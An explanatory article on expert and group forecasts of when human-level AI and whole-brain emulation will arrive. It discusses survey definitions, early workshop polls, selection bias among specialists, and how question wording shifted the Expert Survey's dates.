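# Group Estimates of When Transformative AI and Whole-Brain Emulation Will Arrive, and Which Comes First

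## What is being estimated, and why groups are asked

Forecasts of machine intelligence are estimates of when computers will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. Since the late 2000s, researchers have gathered such estimates from workshop and conference attendees, people who have published on artificial intelligence (AI), expert panels, and online forecasting communities. Several of these groups have also estimated when a human brain could run as software, and whether that will happen before machines reach human ability by other means.

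The answers still differ widely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of specialists and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute questions several times a year. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for human-level AI was 2050 when the institute asked in spring 2026. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but they also gave dates for different events.

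### Human-level AI, transformative AI and whole-brain emulation

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Survey organisers define it differently, usually under the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, defined HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same term but required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Lee, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Only Müller and Bostrom's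 definition would include a machine that could do most jobs, such as accounting, translation and nursing, as well as an average worker but never as well as the best.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, a system that could only design materials and medicines, but did so a thousand times faster than any laboratory, might qualify without being able to hold a conversation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is unclear what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

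Human-level AI could also exist for some time before it transformed anything. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when its effects on society can be measured. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the gap may be much shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

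Whole-brain emulation, or "uploading", is more specific. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish emulation from simulation, which reproduces only outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

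Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders of an emulation would need a complete description of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Such a description would still be hard to produce. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, nobody had recorded every individual neural signal across the whole brain of any animal.

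### Three routes to machine intelligence

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three main routes to human-level AI. On the de novo route, programmers devise their own methods for producing intelligence and do not copy the brain. Present-day chatbots are the nearest existing example. Engineers adjust a program until it predicts text well, and they keep whatever design works, whether or not the brain does anything similar. (The programs' networks of simple connected units do owe something to early ideas about neurons, so the boundary is not sharp.)

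Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain but leaves out most of the biology. Suppose neuroscientists worked out how people form a lasting memory from a single experience, and programmers built a learning system that used the same method. The system would learn somewhat like people do, but it would not have any particular person's memories or character.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom described how emulation could copy one person's brain. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software then traces the connections between neurons, adds a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and runs the result on a powerful computer. If the copy were good enough, it would have the donor's memories and tastes. Bostrom expected cruder copies, with distorted and only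 partly human minds, to come earlier. He also expected work on emulation to produce neuromorphic AI along the way.

### How to read a timeline

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over dates: it spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over the years in which the milestone might arrive, with some of it perhaps left over for "never". Most surveys ask for a few points on that distribution. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A single forecaster who gave those three dates would believe the following:

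| Period | Chance that HLMI first arrives then |
|---|---|
| By 2022 | 10% |
| 2023 to 2040 | 40% |
| 2041 to 2075 | 40% |
| After 2075, or never | 10% |

The 50% date, 2040, is this forecaster's median date, meaning that HLMI is as likely as not to arrive by then. This is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2040, since the chance for any one year around then is only one or two per cent. The 40% of the probability just before the median date covers 18 years, while the 40% just after it covers 35, so the forecaster thinks a long delay is more plausible than an equally early arrival.

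Someone else might answer 2035, 2040 and 2045. Both forecasters would say "2040" if asked for a single year, but they would give a government very different advice. The one with the narrow range sees little danger before the mid-2030s and would be astonished if HLMI had not arrived by 2060. In 2013, the one with the wide range saw a one-in-ten chance of HLMI within a decade, which is high enough to justify some immediate preparation, and also a fair chance that HLMI would not arrive within a working lifetime.

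Dates given for low probabilities are easy to misread. In Grace and colleagues' late-2023 survey, the group forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the forecast will not have failed, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. The answer "never" is also easy to misread. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 respondents chose it for the 90% date, meaning that their confidence in HLMI's arrival would never reach 90%, not that HLMI is impossible.

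Most timelines are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A war or treaty that delayed AI by ten years would therefore not count against these forecasts. Readers who want the unconditional chance of arrival by some date have to allow for such events separately, and will usually end up with somewhat later dates.

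### Why the order matters

People who ask whether emulation or de novo AI will come first mostly want to know what kind of mind to prepare for. An emulation would begin with the motives of the person whose brain was scanned, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know a good deal about human minds. A de novo system would have whatever aims its makers gave it, intentionally or not.

The two technologies therefore call for different preparations. Salamon argued in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that people could use existing knowledge of psychology to plan for emulations, by choosing suitable candidates for scanning and designing institutions that give emulations reasons to behave well. Eth adds that psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. The work for a de novo system is technical and less familiar. Researchers must find ways to specify or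 teach values such as fairness, and then to check that the system has acquired them.

Emulations might also allow more time for safety work. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagined a project four years ahead of its rivals. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than biological ones, those four years would give them four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures for later AI.

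Bostrom is more doubtful in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the objections: psychology describes ordinary people and may be a poor guide to modified emulations; human beings are often not very nice; and AI can be designed so that its makers understand it. Emulations would also probably go on to build de novo AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. Eth accepts that a second transition would follow but thinks that fast, carefully chosen emulations would handle it better than biological researchers could. The dispute depends on how much safer emulations would make the second transition, and nobody has direct evidence about that.

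Even those who would prefer emulation first may hesitate to fund it. Salamon acknowledged that faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would also speed up neuromorphic AI. Bostrom regards that as the most dangerous of the three kinds, because it would be harder to understand than a de novo system and would lack an emulation's human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving all the problems of emulation would be very good, but that solving only some of them would mostly help AI, and that any given programme is much more likely to succeed partially than fully. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who expects the two technologies to arrive close together. Extra funding could then plausibly change which one comes first.

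### Why forecasters rely on judgement, and on many people's

Human-level AI has never arrived before, so forecasters can't estimate its timing from past cases, as an insurer estimates next year's house fires from last year's. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value for the same reason. There is also no accepted theory of how much computing power, data or new insight human-level AI requires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast because it has a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how much progress remained. But even for emulation, researchers don't know which biological details a faithful copy would need.

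That leaves indirect methods, such as extending past trends, looking for similar events in history and building economic models. Someone has to decide which trend to extend and how much weight to give each method, and Grace and colleagues concede that there is no established way to do this well. They turned to AI researchers because researchers know the technology, but warned that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. Sandberg and Bostrom defended weak methods because the stakes may be extremely high and the alternative is to ignore the question. Their argument justifies making an estimate, but not putting much trust in it.

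Asking many people is meant to improve on the judgement of one. Sarma and colleagues write that, in theory, combining forecasts cancels individual biases. Suppose that 100 people each estimate a date, that their typical error is 20 years, and that they are as likely to be too early as too late. Averaging their answers makes the early errors offset most of the late ones. The typical error of the average is the individual error divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 20 divided by 10, or two years.

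The calculation depends on the errors being independent, which means that knowing one person's date was too early must not help you predict whether the next person's was too. If all 100 relied on the same misleading chart, most would err in the same direction, and their average might be little better than one person's guess. Groups with a common outlook do answer alike, so their members are likely to share errors. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence included whole-brain emulation, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors.

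How organisers collect a group's answers affects how much can be learned from them. A forecasting tournament rewards people for doing well. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 participants incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first round, in summer 2025, to see how opinions had changed. A survey of a defined population invites everyone who meets a stated description, or a sample of them, so readers know whom the answers should represent. Grace and colleagues, for instance, heard from 2,778 people who had published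 in six leading AI venues. An informal poll takes answers from whoever is present and willing, as at a workshop in 2009 and a conference in 2011.

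## How early workshops arrived at their estimates

Polls at workshops and conferences usually follow the same steps. An organiser invites people, who listen to talks, discuss them, and then answer a question by raising their hands or filling in a form. The organiser summarises the answers, and other people repeat the summary. Any of these steps can affect the result. A group of mostly brain researchers will probably be unusually hopeful about emulation. If the organiser records only "a large majority", nobody can check later how large it was or how sure its members were.

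Three early gatherings produced group estimates: a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a conference in Oxford in January 2011, and a workshop after that year's summit. Whole-brain emulation was already a familiar subject, partly because of the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a 2007 workshop.

### The 2009 workshop

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation concerned with making very capable AI safe, ran the annual Singularity Summit. The magazine *Reason* put attendance in 2009 at about 900. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that machines able to design smarter machines might transform the world suddenly, and that the process would kill us if nobody controlled it. *Reason*'s reporter also described building AI on top of uploaded human brains as a possible remedy. People who went from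 the summit to the workshop had therefore heard reasons to fear AI, and perhaps a reason to favour uploads, before anyone asked for their opinion.

One participant later wrote in an online discussion that almost everyone, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rest of the institute's people, said they hoped uploads would arrive before AGI, which here meant human-level AI that was not a copy of a brain. The only exceptions were people who were building AGI themselves and were not working on "friendly" AI, the institute's term for AI designed to be reliably good for humanity. A second online account, apparently of the same workshop, said that every attendee wanted emulation to come first. Its writer thought this was mainly because they feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly capable too quickly for anyone to respond, and that optimism about emulation had little to do with it.

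People could share this hope whether they gave uploads a 5% or a 90% chance of arriving first, so it was not a forecast. A reader of the first account nevertheless asked whether the participants had generally agreed that friendly AI was much closer than uploads. The person who replied did not confirm this, but explained that AI and emulation each need their own probability distribution because they depend partly on different inputs. They added that the timing of AI was more uncertain, and that it might well arrive either before or after emulation.

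The people in that discussion who forecast the order disagreed. One thought AGI was far more likely to come first, because hardware powerful enough to run an upload would also let programmers find AI designs by trial and error, and AI developers could use neuroscientists' findings about the brain before anyone finished an upload. Another imagined researchers emulating a one-gram mammal brain at a thousandth of its natural speed, which would take about a millionth of the computing power needed for a human brain at full speed. That demonstration might persuade the military to pay for human emulation. If programmers could then make the software much more efficient, uploads might follow within a few years and arrive before AGI.

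Salamon also summarised the 2009 poll in an abstract for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to this summary, the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow "a safer entrance to AGI". Believing this is different from hoping that emulation would come first. Someone could think uploads safer and still not want to wait for them, perhaps because they expected AI to cure diseases in the meantime.

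The abstract gives two arguments for safety besides the existing knowledge of human psychology. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, so they could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AI. They would also do more thinking per unit of computing power, so they could work out the theory behind a new AI when biological researchers might have relied on sheer computing power. Neither argument is evidence about how soon anyone will be able to scan and run a brain. In the talk on emulation as a platform for safe AGI, Salamon treated timing as a separate problem, and was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Hardware progress was hard to influence. Computational neuroscience, which researchers need in order to interpret brain images, seemed the most likely bottleneck, and more funding might help.

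Secondhand accounts of a workshop could add forecasts as well as leave out exceptions. Cannell (2009), in *Singularity Summit 09*, did not attend the summit and relied on Anders Sandberg's overview to describe its discussion of emulation and AGI. Cannell then gave a personal opinion that AGI was probably easier and could come first, because its builders could borrow from emulation research and would need less computing power and no advanced scanning. Emulation might still come first, since an upload would begin with a lifetime of knowledge while an AGI would have to learn for the equivalent of decades. A hurried reader could easily mistake these guesses for the summit's conclusions. Cannell also wanted uploads to come early to avoid belonging to the last mortal generation, a reason unrelated to AGI safety.

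Neither the participant nor Salamon gave a count, the question's wording or any individual's answer. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that most people at one workshop, including the staff of the institute that ran the summit, preferred emulation to come first or thought it safer. Nobody can derive a date from these accounts, or a probability that emulation would come first.

### The January 2011 poll in Oxford

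Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, kept much better records of a poll they took on 16 January 2011 at a conference run by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where both worked. The programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011) lists talks that day by Bostrom on controlling superintelligence and Yudkowsky on friendly AI. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI, and Randal Koene spoke about moving minds to other hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state when people filled in the form, so it is unclear how many had already heard speakers advocate these different routes to machine intelligence.

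The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress and gave the dates by which they thought such a machine was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, or wrote "never".

The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150, but individual answers varied widely. For the 50% date, a quarter of the answers were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later. The earliest was 2030 and the latest, apart from "never", was 3050. Two people implied that the milestone was impossible, and three more implied that its chance of ever happening was between 50% and 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom introduced the dates as those of the remaining respondents. If they excluded all five people, the medians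 are slightly earlier than the whole group's would have been.

A larger uncertainty comes from the people who did not answer. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms and estimated a response rate of about 41%, which implies that roughly 85 people could have taken part. The other 50 or so were a majority, so the median for the whole audience would have been 2080 or later if they had all expected dates after 2080, and 2040 or earlier if they had all expected dates before 2040. Neither extreme is likely, but the median for the whole audience cannot be determined from the 35 forms.

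On the same form, respondents circled one of three descriptions of the kind of machine that would come first: extremely close to biology, meaning emulation; substantially inspired by biology; or completely artificial, related to the brain as planes are to birds. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose emulation and 12 chose each of the other two. Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this from an even split. If the three options were equally popular in a much larger population, a random sample of 32 would split at least this unevenly about six times in ten.

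Respondents circled the option they thought most likely but did not say how likely they thought it was. The 25% figure for emulation is therefore the share of respondents who chose it, not the probability the group gave it of coming first. A person who put emulation at 34% and each alternative at 33% would have circled the same answer as someone who was certain of emulation. If everyone had put emulation at 30% and each alternative at 35%, nobody would have circled emulation, although the group gave it nearly a one-in-three chance. The answers show that people at this conference did not generally agree on a single route, but they show little else about the order.

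Respondents were asked an open question about which milestone would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years, and their answers show that they imagined different paths to it. Several named the emulation of an animal, such as a simple mammal, a dog or a monkey. Others named an AI that could do AI research as well as a person, or one that could win an Oxford Union-style debate. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed, because otherwise nobody would have funded such a conference.

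The respondents worked in many fields, and the largest groups were philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields in what kind of AI people expected, who they thought would build it, or how well they thought things would turn out. But there were only six philosophers and eight AI researchers, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. People who gave later dates for a 10% chance of AI arriving tended to expect more neutral consequences. People who expect AI to arrive late and change little have less reason to attend a conference about it, so the poll may have missed many of them.

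Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". They had polled a small, self-selected group with a simple questionnaire, and some respondents had come in visiting groups whose members presumably thought alike. The published results include no breakdown by group, so readers cannot correct for this.

Sandberg later repeated the study's warnings in a blog post but left out part of a result. Writing as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg said that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". He also described participants as fairly evenly divided between biologically inspired and completely artificial AI, without listing emulation separately, though a quarter of the respondents had chosen it. If emulation counts as biologically inspired, the split was 20 to 12, which is much less even.

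The blog post also noted that the results fit earlier surveys, and suggested that people who answer such surveys tend to have similar mental models. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since people who think alike are likely to make the same errors.

### A comparison with the AGI-09 survey

One of those earlier surveys took place at AGI-09, a 2009 research conference on artificial general intelligence. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 attendees, all but four of whom were actively doing AI research. As AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes, they combined standard questions with follow-up questions for each person and asked about several milestones. The median dates from the two surveys were as follows:

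| Group and milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09: AI passes a third-grade school test | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09: AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09: AI does Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford 2011: human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their own respondents were somewhat more pessimistic, especially about the later dates. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, which could be much easier than replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobel-quality science is closer to the Oxford definition, which included scientific creativity. For that milestone, the median dates for a 50% chance are only five years apart, but those for a 90% chance differ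 by 50 years.

The Turing test was ambiguous. Some AGI-09 participants asked which version the organisers meant, and the organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one by trickery. Those who didn't ask may have had the easier version in mind. The organisers also asked participants to imagine that AI research received $100 billion in extra funding, but a typing error sometimes changed this to $1 billion. Most answers moved by only a few years anyway.

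AI Impacts found that participants ordered the table's milestones differently, and agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the others. The medians still form a sequence, with schoolwork first, then conversation, then Nobel-quality science. A group's median dates can therefore suggest an order that its members did not agree on.

The two surveys are hardest to compare on the route to human-level AI, because AGI-09 respondents could not choose whole-brain emulation. The organisers offered them a list of software approaches, such as neural networks, evolutionary learning and large hand-built stores of knowledge. A strong majority favoured "integrative designs", which combine several programming methods, whereas the Oxford respondents divided almost evenly among their three options. AI Impacts adds that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic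 about how soon it will arrive. The AGI-09 survey is a fair record of what 21 people close to the field expected, but it contains almost no information about emulation.

### The workshop after the 2011 summit

The Singularity Institute held another workshop, lasting two days, after its 2011 summit. This time, besides stating a preference, participants considered which technology was likely to come first, how good the outcome would be in each case, and whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. The institute then published a short report that described the exercise as an "expert elicitation", a structured attempt to get estimates from knowledgeable people.

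The participants expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation. In the January poll, 12 people had chosen brain-inspired AI and 8 had chosen emulation, but a difference of four people is too small to count as support. The participants also put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. This figure assumes that de novo AI comes first, so it does not measure how likely that is.

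To decide whether to promote emulation, the group needed estimates for all three routes. The overall chance of a good outcome is a sum:

(chance that de novo AI comes first × chance of a good outcome if it does) + (the same product for neuromorphic AI) + (the same product for emulation)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 14% after de novo AI, 8% after neuromorphic AI and 30% after emulation, and that a research programme makes de novo AI ten percentage points less likely to come first. If eight of those points go to neuromorphic AI and two to emulation, the overall chance of a good outcome falls by about 0.2 percentage points. If the points split equally, it rises by 0.5. The same programme could therefore be harmful or helpful depending on how much of its work ends up in neuromorphic AI, which was very hard to estimate in 2011.

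The participants advised against speeding up emulation research. The deciding factor was that such work would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner, which they thought would usually make a good outcome less likely. The institute presented this as the group's current best guess and acknowledged that the elicitation had "many shortcomings".

Readers soon questioned the reasoning online. One pointed out that if an earlier arrival is bad, nobody should speed up de novo AI either. Someone from the institute agreed, said the institute already advised against speeding it up, and accepted that the argument did not rule out supporting particular parts of emulation research, such as those that would help neuromorphic AI least.

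Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. They argued that an engineer could understand how a neuron works without knowing how to build a mind from neurons, just as a programmer could understand how a transistor works without knowing how to write an AI. A third person replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for producing intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. They added that some parts of the brain are simpler than others, so researchers would probably simulate those before they could emulate the whole. This explains how useful partial results could appear early, but not whether a few simulated parts would be enough to build human-level AI.

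Two people in the discussion thought a good outcome was much less likely than the workshop's 14%. One of them wondered whether the two of them should move towards the workshop's estimate or the workshop's participants should move towards theirs. The same reader also wondered whether the workshop had counted partial successes, such as an AI that filled the universe with a single kind of pleasure. This matters because people with the same expectations about the future could give different percentages if they disagreed about whether that outcome was good.

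These two readers also disagreed about how much emulation would help. One argued that fast emulated researchers would speed up dangerous AI projects as much as safety research, so careful developers would still have to get ahead of everyone else. The other thought careful developers would have a better chance in that race than in the existing one. In this reader's view, whoever took a clear lead in emulation would already be so powerful that they would have no strong reason to rush to AGI, and could take the time needed to make it safe.

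At the 2009 workshop a large majority hoped for emulation first or thought it safer, and in 2011 a group convened by the same institute advised against speeding it up. The two positions are compatible, because money spent on emulation might mostly help neuromorphic AI. The 2011 workshop is useful mainly because it made that argument explicit enough for others to criticise. Its percentage and its advice were one group's judgement, and other researchers did not settle on the same view. In the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which Sandberg co-hosted, the organisers noted that no consensus had developed on the worry that emulation research might speed up AGI without making it safer.

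## Who is asked, and what they are asked

People who expected AI to arrive late had little reason to attend the early gatherings, and later, much larger surveys have a milder form of the same problem. People who expect AI to arrive late are also less likely to study it or to return a survey about it, so the responses skew towards early dates.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In one large survey, AI researchers asked about "tasks" and those asked a very similar question about "occupations" gave dates 69 years apart.

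### How selection moves a group's date

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts (a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace), uses a simple model in which a person's expected date depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as general optimism and a view of how technology has developed in the past. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, people in the field will give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random. The same selection happens within the field, because researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly. The bias matters only to the extent that people answer from personal judgement rather than a procedure that others can check, but most AI dates rely heavily on judgement.

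Specialists could expect AI much sooner than other people, and agree with each other more closely, without knowing anything that other people don't. In a hypothetical population, everyone knows the same things about AI and differs only in temperament. Their predicted dates for its arrival follow a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, so about two-thirds of them name a year between 2040 and 2080. If only the half with the earlier dates join the field, the field's mean date is about 2044, because the mean of the lower half of a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the centre, which here is 16 years. The standard deviation within the field is also smaller, at about 12 years.

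Surveying more specialists would not help, since ten thousand of them would also average 2044. Further sorting would make the bias worse. If only the half of the field with earlier dates went to a workshop, the mean date there would be about 2035. Real sorting is presumably weaker. If people in the earlier half of the population were three times as likely to join the field as people in the later half, the field's mean would be 2052, which is still eight years early.

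### Optimism or knowledge?

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares groups using a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. For each prediction, AI Impacts worked out the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The predictions made since 2000 gave these medians:

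| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers predicted dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The figures for futurists and "everyone else" rest on six predictions each and could easily be due to chance. People also made the predictions over a period of at least 12 years, so two people who both said "in 25 years" could appear in the data with quite different dates.

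The gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. Selection would produce a gap that widens this way, because it mostly removes people who forecast late dates. In the example above, the gap between the population and the field is about 7 years for the earliest tenth of each and about 28 years for the latest tenth.

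But AGI researchers may have known more. They had probably thought harder about what human-level AI requires, which could have led them to rule out very late dates. That would also make the gap widest among the least optimistic. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to exclude, and lists several other possible causes, including wishful thinking and the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Readers who think selection caused the gap should push the specialists' dates later, but if they think the cause was expertise, they should find out what the specialists know and perhaps adopt their dates.

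AI Impacts argues that the bias is probably no larger than the gaps between groups, which are at most two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Some of each gap may come from the people who stayed out of the field. In the example, those people average 2076, which is as far from 2060 as the specialists' 2044. In reality, far more people stay out than join, so AI Impacts assigns most of the error to the specialists. The bias matters a good deal because forecasters hear from specialists so often. AI Impacts counts 80% of the recorded surveys as aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those as aimed at AGI researchers.

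To separate the two explanations, a survey organiser would need to measure knowledge separately from enthusiasm. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise from 0 to 9, but enthusiasts may well rate themselves highly. Comparing forecasts with events is a better test. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, but by less than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly geopolitical questions. That result favours the expertise explanation, though a group that predicted early arrival for no good reason would also look well informed during a period of fast progress.

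The same puzzle has appeared more recently within AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that this automation would produce explosive growth. Company staff may know more, since they work with models that nobody outside has seen, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work at those companies.

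Selection can continue after the organiser has chosen whom to ask. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey did not have to attend an event, but only about 15% of those invited took part. A reader of Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks had often left the invitation unopened and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the results, but it cannot show whether, among otherwise similar researchers, those who expected AI soon were more willing to answer.

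### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the Expert Survey as the longest-running survey of its kind. In each of the first three rounds, the organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions about the most advanced stages of automation.

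Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which the survey defined in terms of every task. The others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts for a 50% chance were as follows:

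| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents received one question or the other at random, so selection cannot explain the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

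Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they and others have proposed several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered about occupations might have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. To produce the gap, though, they would have had to think such events very likely and notice that their version of the form lacked this condition. Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. The phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest actual replacement, but if respondents read it that way, many researchers must expect people to keep working for decades after machines can do every job.

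A more promising explanation is that people may have pictured a task as something short and well specified, such as translating a document. An occupation also includes vague responsibilities, such as keeping clients happy or noticing that a project has gone wrong, and many occupations involve physical work. Someone who took "tasks" to mean mental tasks and "occupations" to include plumbing would give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves.

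The examples on the form could have strengthened this impression. People who answered about HLMI first considered four items from a list of 39 tasks, while the others first considered four particular occupations. Respondents expected two of those occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, to be automated later than any task on the list. People who had just been thinking about surgeons would probably give a later date for everything.

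Some respondents may also have balked at what full automation implies. If machines can do every job, they can do the jobs of chief executives, generals and ministers, and a researcher who thinks of AI as a tool that people control may therefore predict that full automation is far off. Machines that can do every task could also do those jobs, but the word "occupation" makes this harder to overlook.

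These explanations could all be partly right. An organiser could test some of them by asking the same people both questions, or by checking whether people who happened to see harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The answers also varied with how the question was framed. Some respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and others gave its probability after a stated number of years. The second group's answers implied dates about 20 years later. Many researchers probably had no settled forecast before they opened the form, and worked one out from what was on it.

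The two forecasts are much closer at the early end. In 2023 the researchers' date for a 10% chance of full automation was 2037, ten years after their 10% date for HLMI. The late dates are less direct evidence of what people thought. Respondents who gave probabilities for stated numbers of years were asked about at most 50 years ahead (2073 in the 2023 survey), so any later date for them comes from a curve that analysts fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024) describes the judgements involved in fitting such curves in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Merging the HLMI and full automation questions gives a single 50% date of 2073.

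Most people who cite the survey mention only the HLMI date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged this problem, describing its headline figure as "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The 2023 data support "Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" about as well as "researchers expect it by 2116", which would have made a very different headline.

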